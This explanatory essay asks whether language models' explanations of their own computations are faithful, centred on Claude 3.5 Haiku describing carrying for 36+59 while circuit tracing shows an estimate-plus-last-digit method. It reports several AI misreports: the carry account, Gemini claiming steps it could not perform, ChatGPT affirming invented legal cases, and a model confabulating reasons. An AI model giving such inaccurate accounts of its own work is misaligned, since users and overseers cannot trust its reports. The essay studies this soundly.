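# When a language model explains how it did a sum: is the stated reasoning faithful?

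## What is asked when a model is asked how it got a sum

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can produce an explanation for almost any answer they give. The explanation is more text from the same model, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does match, and a two-digit sum is about the simplest case anyone has studied.

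In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku to give the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones digits, 6 and 9, to get 15, carried the 1, and added that 1 to the 3 and the 5 to get nine tens, making 95. The researchers then traced the internal activity that had produced the 95 and found that the model had used a different procedure, estimating the sum roughly while separately calculating its exact last digit.

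"How did you get that?" can be a request to show that the answer is right or a request to explain what produced it. A pupil who hears it from a teacher may take it the first way, and then any valid method will do. Claude's reply fully demonstrates that 95 is right, but it is written in the first person and the past tense, so most readers would take it as a report of what the model did. Whether that report is correct depends on facts about the model that don't appear in the conversation.

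### One word, one pass

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. To choose the next token, the network runs all the text so far through a stack of layers and produces a probability for each token that could follow. This run is called a forward pass. The chosen token is added to the text, and another pass begins. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, Claude builds its responses in order, from the prompt and what it has already generated, and cannot go back to edit them unless a user lets it do so in a later prompt.

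The instruction to answer in one word matters because it keeps the model from writing out its working. Claude 3.5 Haiku handles 95 as a single token, so it had to compute the sum by the end of one forward pass. Had it first written that 6 and 9 make 15, later passes could have used those words. With a one-word answer, any intermediate result exists only as activity inside the network. There are limits to what a model can do this way, though adding 36 and 59 is well inside them. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the capability gains since GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to reasoning that models write out, and less to additional reasoning within a single pass.

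The explanation comes from later passes, one for each of the few dozen tokens in the reply. By then the model's input includes the question, the answer 95 and the request to explain it. Eftekharizadeh (2026) raises the concern in *What Would Falsify It?* that this later computation may not use whatever produced the answer, and could construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone. That would be easy for 36+59. Anyone who learned addition at school can write the carrying explanation from the two numbers and the 95, without knowing how Claude or anyone else did the sum.

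Attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, let a later pass draw on internal activity at earlier positions, including the position where the model computed the sum. The explanation could therefore depend on the computation it describes, a dependence Eftekharizadeh calls causal access. Whether it does is an empirical question that can't be answered from the words of the reply.

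Lindsey and colleagues suggest why the model's explanation might differ from its computation in this case. The model learned to explain sums by simulating explanations in its training data, but it learned to do them through the automatic adjustment of its internal connections, which did not require its method to resemble the one in schoolbooks. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, presents this only as something that may be true. That caution seems right, because a single exchange about one sum does not test a hypothesis about training. If the hypothesis is correct, different training might make explanations more faithful, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines that possibility.

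### Before the answer or after it

A self-explanation is a model's own account, given after the answer, of how or why it answered as it did. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer and can use in reaching it. On the page they can look identical. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, expresses the difference in terms of what depends on what. Write x for the question, y for the answer and z for an explanation. A system that answers first and explains later works like this:

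y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)

The symbol ~ means "drawn from", and p(y | x) is the probability of each possible answer given the question. The explanation z does not appear in the first step, so it cannot have influenced the answer. With r for a chain of thought, the order changes:

r ~ p(r | x), then y ~ p(y | x, r)

In this case the answer can depend on the written reasoning, though the formula also covers a model that writes a page of working that has no effect on the answer. One can test for dependence by altering the working and checking whether the answer changes. This test can't be applied to Claude's reply about the carry, because deleting that reply or replacing it with nonsense would not change the answer of 95.

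The literature often uses these terms more loosely. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024), for instance, counts chains of thought as one form of self-explanation. For the sum, the terms are worth keeping apart because a finding about what a model writes while working towards an answer may not apply to what it writes when asked about the answer afterwards.

### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

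Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the computation that produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that the two must be kept separate and that human opinion of an explanation therefore cannot measure its faithfulness. People who need the explanation don't already understand the model, so they can only rate how good the explanation looks. A maths teacher marking Claude's reply, or a researcher scoring it against a worked solution from a textbook, would be measuring plausibility.

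An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its decisions. It highlights random content words when its decision is correct and random punctuation marks when its decision is wrong. People using this system would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation looks silly and would make them doubt the system's decision, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides.

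Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation short enough to read must omit something, so a critic who searches long enough will find a mismatch in any of them. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, and perhaps for a given input. This suits the sum quite well, because a reply about column addition might match how the model computed the final digits but not how it handled the carry, and a flat verdict of "unfaithful" would hide the partial match.

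A model's explanation can't be checked against the true account of how it got the sum, because nobody has that account. Sun points out that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy with its own assumptions, and different proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

### Features, probes and interventions

Some of those proxies involve examining the network's internal activity. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because they typically perform several unrelated functions. To get around this, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for parts of the network. The substitute breaks the network's activity down into features, which are patterns that stand for something interpretable, such as "Texas" or "the sum ends in 5". Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active, so the name is an interpretation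 and can be wrong.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity off a model's internal activity. If it succeeds on new examples, that activity contains the information. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used probes to find where in a network the result of an addition becomes readable. In the first layers, the probes barely beat guessing. Their accuracy rose sharply around layer 16 and stayed close to 100% from layer 19. Probes for the carries in three-digit sums also came close to 100% by layer 19.

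An intervention deliberately changes a model's internal activity to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. When a sentence breaks off just before naming the capital of whichever state Dallas is in, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, the model continued with "Sacramento" instead. This is good evidence that the model was using an intermediate step about the state. In the companion paper on method, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) ran similar interventions on addition.

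Probes and interventions can give conflicting results about the same quantity, such as the carry. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that probes could recover the carries from the activity of Olmo 3, an openly available model. Dalton then paired problems that had opposite carries coming into one column and copied activity from one problem into the other. If that activity held the carry the model was using, the digit in that column should change and every other digit should stay the same. This never happened in 64 test pairs. A more elaborate method, which learns what part of the activity to swap, produced this result in 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for a later version. Perhaps the carry is spread through the network in a form that such methods miss, or perhaps the methods were applied at the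 wrong place; Dalton's results don't show which. A successful probe is not enough to show that a model uses the carry because, as Eftekharizadeh stresses, information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does next.

### Why a sum

Addition is convenient for studying this because anyone can check the answer. Dalton notes that the problem requires no deep knowledge and that the intermediate steps of the usual method, the digit and the carry in each column, are simple and always known. One can also write the method down exactly. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for techniques for looking inside models, sets out column addition as a causal model, meaning a chain of variables in which earlier ones determine later ones. For 57+66, the ones digits, 7 and 6, give a final 3 and a carried 1. The tens digits, 5 and 6, plus the carry give 12, the first two digits of 123.

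Other methods for 36+59 are just as exact. One can add 60 to 36 and subtract 1, or add 30 to 50 and 6 to 9, then add the results. All of these methods give 95, but they go through different intermediate numbers, and adding 60 then subtracting 1 involves no carry. A model's statement that it carried the 1 is therefore a definite claim about what happened, and it could be false. It is much harder to say what would make a model's explanation false when the question is why it classified a film review as negative.

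When a chatbot explains why it recommended a product or turned down a request, its stated reasons might differ from the real causes because training favoured respectable-sounding reasons. But nobody gains from a false account of how it added 36 and 59. The procedure that Anthropic's researchers traced is as innocuous as carrying the one, so concealment is a poor explanation of the mismatch. We have to consider the more basic possibility that the passes that wrote the reply did not draw on the computation at all.

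One weakness of the example is that carrying is the standard schoolbook method. A model with no information about its own workings would probably report it, and so would a model that did carry and could detect that it had. The reply alone doesn't show which kind of model gave it.

Explanations matter more when the answer is harder to check than Claude's sum of 36+59, and people already rely on them in such cases. Eftekharizadeh lists three uses: debugging, judging whether stated reasons are the real ones, and giving users a justification to trust. Suppose a model got a sum wrong and explained that it had forgotten to carry. A developer who believed this might train it on carrying, and so try to fix a step the model never performs. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with higher stakes, in which a doctor accepts an unfaithful explanation of a diagnosis and treats the patient accordingly.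 Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who mistakes a plausible account of a reoffending prediction for the model's actual reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks for "the right answer for the right reason", because that would let people trust these systems.

Self-explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that the explanations of every model it examined helped other models predict how the explained model would behave. Claude's explanation can help with prediction even if it is wrong about how Claude did the sum, because someone who believed that Claude carries the 1 would still predict 95.

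## What a faithful account of a sum would have to say

Column addition gets from 36 and 59 to 95 by carrying a 1, while rounding adds 36 and 60 to get 96, then subtracts 1. Someone who had met this sum often enough could just remember the answer, as most adults remember 7+8, without any intermediate numbers. A large network could conceivably remember every such sum, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers.

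A less familiar method combines a rough total with an exact last digit. Suppose a system estimates that the sum is about 92 and works out from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the system answers 95. Since numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, this method gives the true sum whenever the rough total is off by less than 5. If the rough total is off by more than 5 but less than 15, the answer is wrong by exactly ten. No step carries a 1, and any effect the 6 and the 9 have on the tens digit comes through the rough total.

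Anthropic's researchers found a procedure of this kind in Claude. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, use it to warn against inferring that a system lacks a sound method just because it relies on a simple heuristic. The estimate and the last digit together determine the answer, though neither would be enough alone.

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a computation can be described. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, illustrates them with a cash register. The first level is the theory of addition, which includes the fact that the order of the numbers makes no difference. The second is the algorithm, for instance adding the least significant digits first and carrying. The third is the wires and transistors. All the methods above satisfy the same theory with different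 algorithms, and "How did you get that?" is normally a question about the algorithm.

### Telling the methods apart

Every method gives 95, so we can't tell from the answer which one a model used. More correct answers wouldn't help, because column addition and rounding give the same result for every pair of whole numbers. Addition is therefore a clear counterexample to an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found beneath many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They stated the assumption so that others could debate it. A test based on this assumption would penalize an explanation method for giving different accounts of a model that carries and a model that rounds, even though the accounts should differ.

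Another assumption on their list is that each part of an input contributes to the result independently of the other parts. Explanations that highlight the important words in a text depend on it. The digits in a sum don't contribute independently. Replacing the 6 in 36+59 with a 0 lowers the tens digit of the answer from 9 to 8, but the same replacement in 36+51 leaves the tens digit at 8. Highlighting would be uninformative anyway, since every one of these methods needs all four digits.

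Mistakes are more informative. A model that rounds and then forgets to adjust gives 96, and one that adjusts in the wrong direction gives 97. An answer of 85 is harder to interpret, because it could come from column addition with a missed carry or from a rough total of 88, which is closer to 85 than to 95. To separate these explanations, we have to look at which sums the model gets wrong by ten.

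Two hypothetical adders are both faulty. One does column addition but always drops the carry. The other estimates the total by adding the tens and allowing 9 for the ones, whatever they are, then picks the number closest to that estimate that has the correct last digit.

| Sum | Correct answer | Column addition, carry dropped | Tens plus 9, with exact last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36+59 | 95 | 85 | 85 |
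| 36+54 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| 31+52 | 83 | 83 | 93 |

Dropping the carry makes the answer ten too low in every sum that needs a carry and doesn't affect the others. The inaccurate rough total causes errors only when the ones digits have a very small or very large total. With a very small total, the answer is ten too high. A real model's errors would be messier, since a column adder might sometimes carry a 1 that it shouldn't and get 93 for 31+52, for example. The two patterns would still look quite different over several hundred sums, though a single answer of 85 would barely help to tell them apart.

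If a model always gets two-digit sums right, researchers have no errors to study, so they have to intervene in its computation. As a hypothetical example, suppose they could make the ones digits count as 1 and 2 while a model was adding 36 and 59, and leave everything else in the network unchanged. A model using column addition would add 1 and 2 to get 3, carry nothing, add 3 and 5 to get 8, and answer 83. A model using a rough total would still estimate "near 92", but would now combine it with "ending in 3" and answer 93. Both answers are wrong for 36+59, but which one the model gave would help show which method it used.

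The answer will be 93 only if the rough total doesn't depend on the altered digits. If it does, the rough total will fall to about 83 and the answer will be 83, as it would be with column addition. Rounding and recall would probably give 83 too, since they would in effect be adding 31 and 52, so that answer would be consistent with several methods. An answer of 93 would be more informative, though a column adder could also produce it if it worked out the carry in a part of the network that the change didn't reach. One check would be to restore the ones digits and lower the rough total from 92 to 72. If the answer became 75, it would be hard to explain by column addition, which doesn't use a rough total.

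The question of which method a model used may also have more than one correct answer. Queloz and Beckmann describe work on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which researchers searched twenty times for a part of the network that could perform a given task by itself and found several, with little overlap. If a model could both carry and estimate, disabling the carry might not change its answer of 95, which would wrongly suggest that the model never carried.

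### Accuracy, causal access and prediction

An explanation should meet three standards, though it may meet any one without the others. It should be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes the procedure the model used. It should be correct because the model has causal access to that procedure, not by luck. And it should help someone predict the model's other answers.

Suppose a model has learned from textbooks to describe carrying whenever it is asked how it did a sum, and that it does in fact carry. Its explanation is faithful, but only by luck, because it might still describe carrying if its developers retrained it to round. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a later Anthropic study, rules out such cases by requiring that a description be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the internal state had been different. The paper's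 example of an ungrounded description is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, also require a causal link between a model's internal state and its report. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Other steps were less plainly false, such as choosing a simple rhyme scheme, which might, on a generous reading, correspond to something that happened as it generated the lines. Comșa and Shanahan still declined to count the report as introspection, because they thought imitation of human writers explained the text much better than any link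 to the model's internal states.

They do accept some links that Lindsey would not. In their other case, an earlier Gemini model correctly judged from the style of its recent responses that its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was low. They counted this as a minimal form of introspection, but Lindsey excludes anything a model could infer from its own earlier output. The disagreement hardly matters for a one-word answer to a sum, because the model can't infer from "95" how it added. Any causal access would have to run through internal activity. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a design suited to this situation, changing a model's internal activity but not the visible text, so the text can't carry the change into the report.

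Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate test, forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's decision. With sums, this tests very little as long as the model is right, because all the accounts predict the same answer. Their predictions differ for errors and interventions. An observer who thinks that a model carries will expect its errors of ten to depend on whether the sum has a carry, and will expect 83 in the thought experiment. Researchers have measured simulatability on other tasks, where a model's answers are less uniform.

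A model's explanation can be inaccurate even when it has causal access to the computation. For example, a model could add by combining a rough total with the last digit, but give the explanation "I carried the 1" whenever the rough total reaches a higher ten than the tens digits alone would give. For 36+59, the tens digits give 80 and the rough total is past 90, so the explanation would include a carry. For 31+52, it would be that there was nothing to carry. Both explanations would change if the computation changed, but they describe a procedure that the model never uses.

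### How much detail is enough

If a model did use a rough total and an exact last digit, a faithful explanation of its answer might read:

> I estimated the sum at about 92. Separately, I worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the sum had to end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

This leaves out nearly everything that happened in the network, including how the model made the estimate and whether it remembered or calculated that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Since every readable explanation omits something, Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging whether an explanation is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful. The account above might meet that standard for most two-digit sums but fail for 36+60, where a model could have a shortcut.

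However, leaving things out is different from getting them wrong. The carrying explanation also omits the wiring, and nobody would object to that. If the model used a rough total, the carrying explanation is wrong at Marr's algorithmic level because it includes a step that didn't occur, and adding detail about the wiring wouldn't correct that.

A faithful account also has to explain how the model used the intermediate numbers, not just list them. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *State over Tokens* with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate the 42 from the five numbers before it, as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. But someone who saw only those five numbers would not know how the program combined them to get 42. Similarly, "92, then 5, then 95" would not show what the model did with the 92 and the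 5. The sample explanation is better because it includes the operation of choosing the closest number with the right ending.

How much detail to add beyond that depends on the explanation's purpose. The sample has enough detail to predict 93 in the thought experiment. "I combined two calculations" would be true of the same model but wouldn't predict anything. A developer who wanted to know why a model kept answering 85 would need more than the sample gives, in particular where the rough total came from and why it was low.

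### Does a separate run rule out causal access?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's explanation of its own output cannot have the causal access described above. Sarkar distinguishes "mechanismal explanations", which derive from facts about a model's workings such as its training data, weights or internal activity, from "exoplanations", which look like explanations but have no such basis. Sarkar describes a model's response to a request for an explanation as "simply another execution of the language model". If the facts about how the model produced the first output aren't accessible during this execution, the explanation can't reflect them. Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt makes no difference, because the explanation would still lack a basis in the mechanism.

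A lot depends on the "if". The explanation does come from later forward passes, but it doesn't follow that those passes are cut off from the earlier one. In a mathematical treatment of how such models generate text, Pakniyat (2026) proves a result that bears directly on this. Write h(i, ℓ, s) for the internal activity at position i after layer ℓ when the network reads the text s. If a new token w is added to the end, then for every position i that was already in the text and every layer ℓ:

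h(i, ℓ, s + w) = h(i, ℓ, s)

This is because, when these models process a position, attention gives later positions a weight of zero, and the other operations work on one position at a time. New text therefore can't change the activity at old positions in the first layer, so it can't change what the second layer receives there, and the same is true for every layer above.

For the sum, this means the activity from which the model produced 95 is still there, unchanged, when it writes its explanation. In practice the software stores the parts that later positions need. Levy and colleagues prefer to describe the text as the only thing that persists from one pass to the next, but they add that the model recreates its earlier internal states "exactly the same" each time. Their description therefore doesn't support Sarkar. The "separate run" includes the original computation, and it makes no difference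 to the explanation whether the software stored the earlier states or computed them again.

This is guaranteed only if the same model writes the explanation and the earlier text is still in place. In a very long conversation, the software may drop the beginning. Later positions can also read, at each layer, only what earlier positions held on entering that layer. A rough total that formed late in the network would therefore leave few layers in which to turn it into words, and later positions can't read the final layer's output at all. Sarkar's claim is stronger for training data and weights than for activity. The weights act in every pass, but attention can't look them up at earlier positions. This matters little for a report on the sum, since the model would need only the 92, the 5 and what it did with them.

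The proof shows that the route exists, and Lindsey provides evidence that models sometimes use it. Lindsey asked Claude models to say what word came to mind as they read a sentence, but filled in the answer with a random word such as "bread". Asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say it, the models typically replied that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated this while adding the activity pattern for "bread" to the network at the positions of the original sentence. The visible conversation was the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often. Adding the pattern after the forced word did not have a similar effect. So the model's later answer about an earlier output depended on the internal activity that came before that output, not only on the text.

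Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable, and the experiment did not involve arithmetic. When Opus 4.1 accepted the word, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. A model can evidently have causal access to one fact and invent the rest in the same reply, and it might do the same when describing a calculation with several steps.

Sarkar's argument therefore doesn't establish that models cannot explain themselves. A more modest version rests on the studies Sarkar cites, in which models misdescribe the reasons for their outputs. It holds that nobody should assume a model has access to the causes of its outputs without evidence, and that a fluent explanation is not evidence. That seems right, and it allows that some explanations are faithful.

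### Proving the answer and reporting the method

All this may misread the question. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) raises this objection to the complaint that language models "cannot explain themselves". It argues that when we ask someone "Why did you say that?", we usually want reasons that would make sense of the answer. We don't expect a report on neurons, which no human could give, so it is unfair to demand the equivalent from a model. Sarkar accepts part of this. People's explanations of their behaviour rarely mention low-level psychology or neurology and are still useful, and an account of a spreadsheet formula is far more useful than an account of the model to someone using an AI system to write that formula.

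The objection is strong in the case of the sum, because the carrying explanation proves the answer no matter who writes it or how they first got the answer. Levy and colleagues use "rationalization" to mean a series of steps that leads to an answer and lets a reader verify it, and the carrying explanation is a very good one. A user who only wants to check a bill has no reason to care whether it also describes how the model actually did the sum.

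But the objection leaves out a third option. Between reporting on neurons and proving the answer, a speaker can describe the algorithm they used, in Marr's sense, and people do this all the time. "I rounded 59 up to 60 and took 1 off" mentions no neurons and is easy to follow, but it is a claim about what happened and can be false. If the speaker had really added in columns, it would still prove the answer but would misreport how they got it. A model could avoid this problem by writing "here is one way to check the answer", which makes no claim about its own procedure. Sarkar similarly recommends that a model asked to explain itself first state that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer.

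The difference between justifying an answer and reporting how it was reached matters in practice when the answer is wrong. There is no sound proof that 36+59 is 85, so a model asked to justify 85 must either make a mistake in the steps or abandon the answer. But a report such as "my estimate was 88, and the closest number ending in 5 was 85" would be a good account of how the error came about. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that we should be able to explain incorrect predictions as well as correct ones, so they object to scoring explanations against answers that people have marked as right.

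A justification is also only as good as the reader's ability to check it. Anyone can check the carrying in a sum. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a legal brief with cases invented by ChatGPT. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in the standard legal databases. If they had looked there, they would have learned that the case was invented. Instead, they trusted the reply as if ChatGPT had special knowledge of where its output came from, but only a faithful report could deserve that trust.

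Even a reader who checks the proof and accepts it can't safely conclude that the model does sums the way it explains them. When a pupil explains carrying correctly, a teacher will reasonably expect the pupil to add by carrying and to handle larger sums the same way. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this expectation works fairly well for people but is unsafe for language models, because the parts of a network that explain a task may have little to do with the parts that perform it. In their other example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines must rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. Given a poem to complete whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked, it correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

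## The traced case of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59

To check Claude's explanation of the sum, Anthropic's researchers needed a description of its procedure that didn't come from Claude. They used circuit tracing, which works out which features influenced which others on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method and used 36+59 as a worked example. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to the conversation in which Claude explained the sum.

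### How circuit tracing works

Besides attention, a layer of a language model typically has a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes the information at each position with neurons. Circuit tracing leaves attention alone and replaces the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to turn the MLPs' inputs into the same outputs using features instead of neurons. If x(ℓ) is the activity entering the MLP in layer ℓ, the transcoder computes:

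a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = V(1→ℓ) a(1) + V(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + V(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The first line gives the strength of every feature in layer ℓ, and JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. The second line adds up the contributions of features in this layer and all earlier layers to get ŷ(ℓ), an estimate of the MLP's output. W and V are tables of numbers that the transcoder learns. Its training penalized any gap between ŷ(ℓ) and the real output, as well as having many features active at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

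Swapping this transcoder in for the MLPs gives a replacement model that only approximates the original. The transcoder's normalized reconstruction error for Haiku was about 22%. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases, which excluded very predictable tokens. When the researchers study one prompt, they therefore add the missing difference back at each layer as an error term and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but it might use a different method to get there, just as column addition and rounding both give 95.

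Within the corrected replacement, the direct effect of one feature on another is the strength of the first multiplied by a fixed weight, and the total input to a feature is the sum of these effects. An attribution graph is a diagram of the effects, from the tokens of the prompt through the features to the answer. Error terms feed into the graph but have no inputs themselves, so nobody can trace where they came from. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A program removes the features and links that matter least to the answer, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough.

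The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers set a group of features in the original model to the negative of its normal strength and measure the effects on other features and on the answer. They choose the labels and groups before measuring, which guards against fitting the explanation to the results. A match between the graph and a feature's direct effect on the next feature is weaker evidence than it looks, because both come from the same weights and are nearly certain to agree. Lindsey and colleagues regard the effect on the model's answer as the most important check.

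### Plotting features over 10,000 sums

For addition, researchers have a more reliable way to label features than reading the texts that activate them. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude on the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign. (Claude doesn't need the "calc:" prefix, but the researchers kept it to allow comparison with the small research model, which adds much better with it.) They plotted each feature's activity on a grid with a on one axis and b on the other. For sums of this size, this operand plot completely describes what the feature responds to.

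Pairs of numbers with the same total lie on a diagonal of the grid, so a feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band. A feature for sums ending in 5 appears as twenty thin diagonals, one for each of the totals 5, 15, and so on up to 195. A feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 appears as a lattice of separate dots. Before they had the plots, the researchers mistook a feature of this last kind for a "sum ends in 5" feature, because of what tended to follow it in ordinary text. The grid shows the difference, since 7+8 also ends in 5 but lies off the lattice.

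Claude got all 10,000 sums right, so any test of its method had to come from interventions.

### From 36 and 59 to 95

The graph for 36+59 has a low-precision pathway and a last-digit pathway. In the low-precision pathway, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. In the last-digit pathway, a feature for a number ending in 9 feeds a feature for adding a number that ends in exactly 9. This feeds a feature for 6 plus 9 in the last place, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The labels in the low-precision pathway mark roughly where on the grid a feature responds, so they need not add up exactly (36 plus 60 is 96, not 92).

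Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle of each pathway lookup-table features, because they link a combination of inputs to a property of the result. Claude has in effect memorized the addition table for single digits, as many people have. Ameisen and colleagues show why the network needs this middle stage. The input to a feature that reads directly from the two numbers is a contribution from the first plus a contribution from the second, f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y). It follows that:

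f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, because a feature that responded to both 1+4 and 2+3 would also have to respond to 1+3 or 2+4. The same argument rules out a one-step feature for sums near 92, because a feature that responded to both 30+62 and 62+30 would also have to respond to 30+30 or 62+62.

The pathways join at the end to give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. Each feature raises the scores of the answers it is compatible with, and 95 gets support from both pathways, so the network finds it without measuring distances. Ameisen and colleagues found almost no features that represented the complete answer before the very last layers.

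The two-pathway description is a simplification. The fuller graph in Ameisen and colleagues' paper has a third pathway of moderate precision between the other two, and a late feature for sums ending in 95. Their addition graphs also include a feature that promotes numbers beginning with 9. These extra parts matter for interpreting the interventions.

### The same lookup feature in other texts

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation had begun at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. They also found it active in a column of costs that rose by $8,970 a row from $26,880, where the next figure would start with 35.

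Academic citations were a common case. In one, the model had to predict the publication year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so counting volumes from 1959 gives 1959 + 36, or 1995. The attribution graph for this citation contained five features recognizable from the plain sum, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

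Claude can also use such a result without giving it as the answer. When it completed "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4+5 pushed towards an answer of 9, but signs in the prompt of a multiplication still to come led other features to use the 9 as an intermediate step.

This reuse is good evidence that the researchers labelled the 6+9 feature correctly, because a feature that responded only to the format of arithmetic problems should not be active in a list of references. It also suggests that the model used quite general machinery for the sum in the conversation.

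### Do the interventions rule out a carry?

Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing the last-digit feature for either 36 or 59 weakened the whole last-digit pathway but left the low-precision pathway, including "near 92", mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the low-precision pathway but not the last-digit pathway. These results match the graph's prediction and show that the two pathways are largely separate.

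The effects on the answer are harder to interpret. With "ends in 6" suppressed, Claude confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. With "ends in 9" suppressed, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the last place would have given 92. The researchers warn against reading much into such numbers.

Column addition could also have produced both answers. Ones digits of 9 and 9 make 18, which gives a final 8 and a carried 1, and 3+5+1 is 9, hence 98. Any ones digits that total 11 would give 91 in the same way. Column addition fits 98 better than the rule of choosing the nearest number to 92 with the right ending. That rule would give 88, which is 4 away from 92, while 98 is 6 away. Some other signal must have kept the tens digit at 9. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to the other magnitude features, and the moderate-precision pathway and the feature for numbers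 beginning with 9 are obvious candidates. The nearest-number rule is a useful summary of how Claude reached 95, but it is incomplete and gives the wrong answer for the intervention that produced 98.

The citation example has the same weakness. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6+9 lookup feature with the one for 9+9, and Claude's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows the lookup feature helps determine the last digit. But 6+9 and 9+9 both carry a 1, so someone adding 59 and 36 in columns would also go from 95 to 98 if they used 9+9 instead of 6+9 in the ones column.

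Two results count against a carry, though neither is decisive. First, the tens digit survived when the researchers suppressed the last-digit features. If Claude had obtained a carry from those features, suppressing them might have removed it and produced an answer in the eighties. However, pushing a feature to the negative of its normal strength doesn't neatly delete a digit, and Claude might compute a carry from the ones digits somewhere else. Second, suppressing the 6+9 lookup features spread the answer over a range of about five numbers. A column adder that had lost the last digit but kept the tens digit would have ten candidates left, 90 to 99. The narrower spread suggests that Claude had a finer estimate of the total than the tens digit alone, which column addition doesn't produce.

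A more decisive test would swap in a lookup feature for digits that don't carry, such as 1+2. This would resemble the thought experiment in which column addition gives 83 and a rough total gives 93. In the citation, the corresponding years would be 1983 and 1993. Neither paper reports such a swap, although the researchers evidently could have done it.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a test of this kind on other models. The test altered the part of the network that handles the units digit so that the new digits would produce a carry, then checked whether the tens digit rose by one, giving, for instance, 582 instead of 572. The paper interprets the results as further evidence that these models have separate circuits for each digit position, but results from other models can't show what Claude does.

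### The explanation clause by clause

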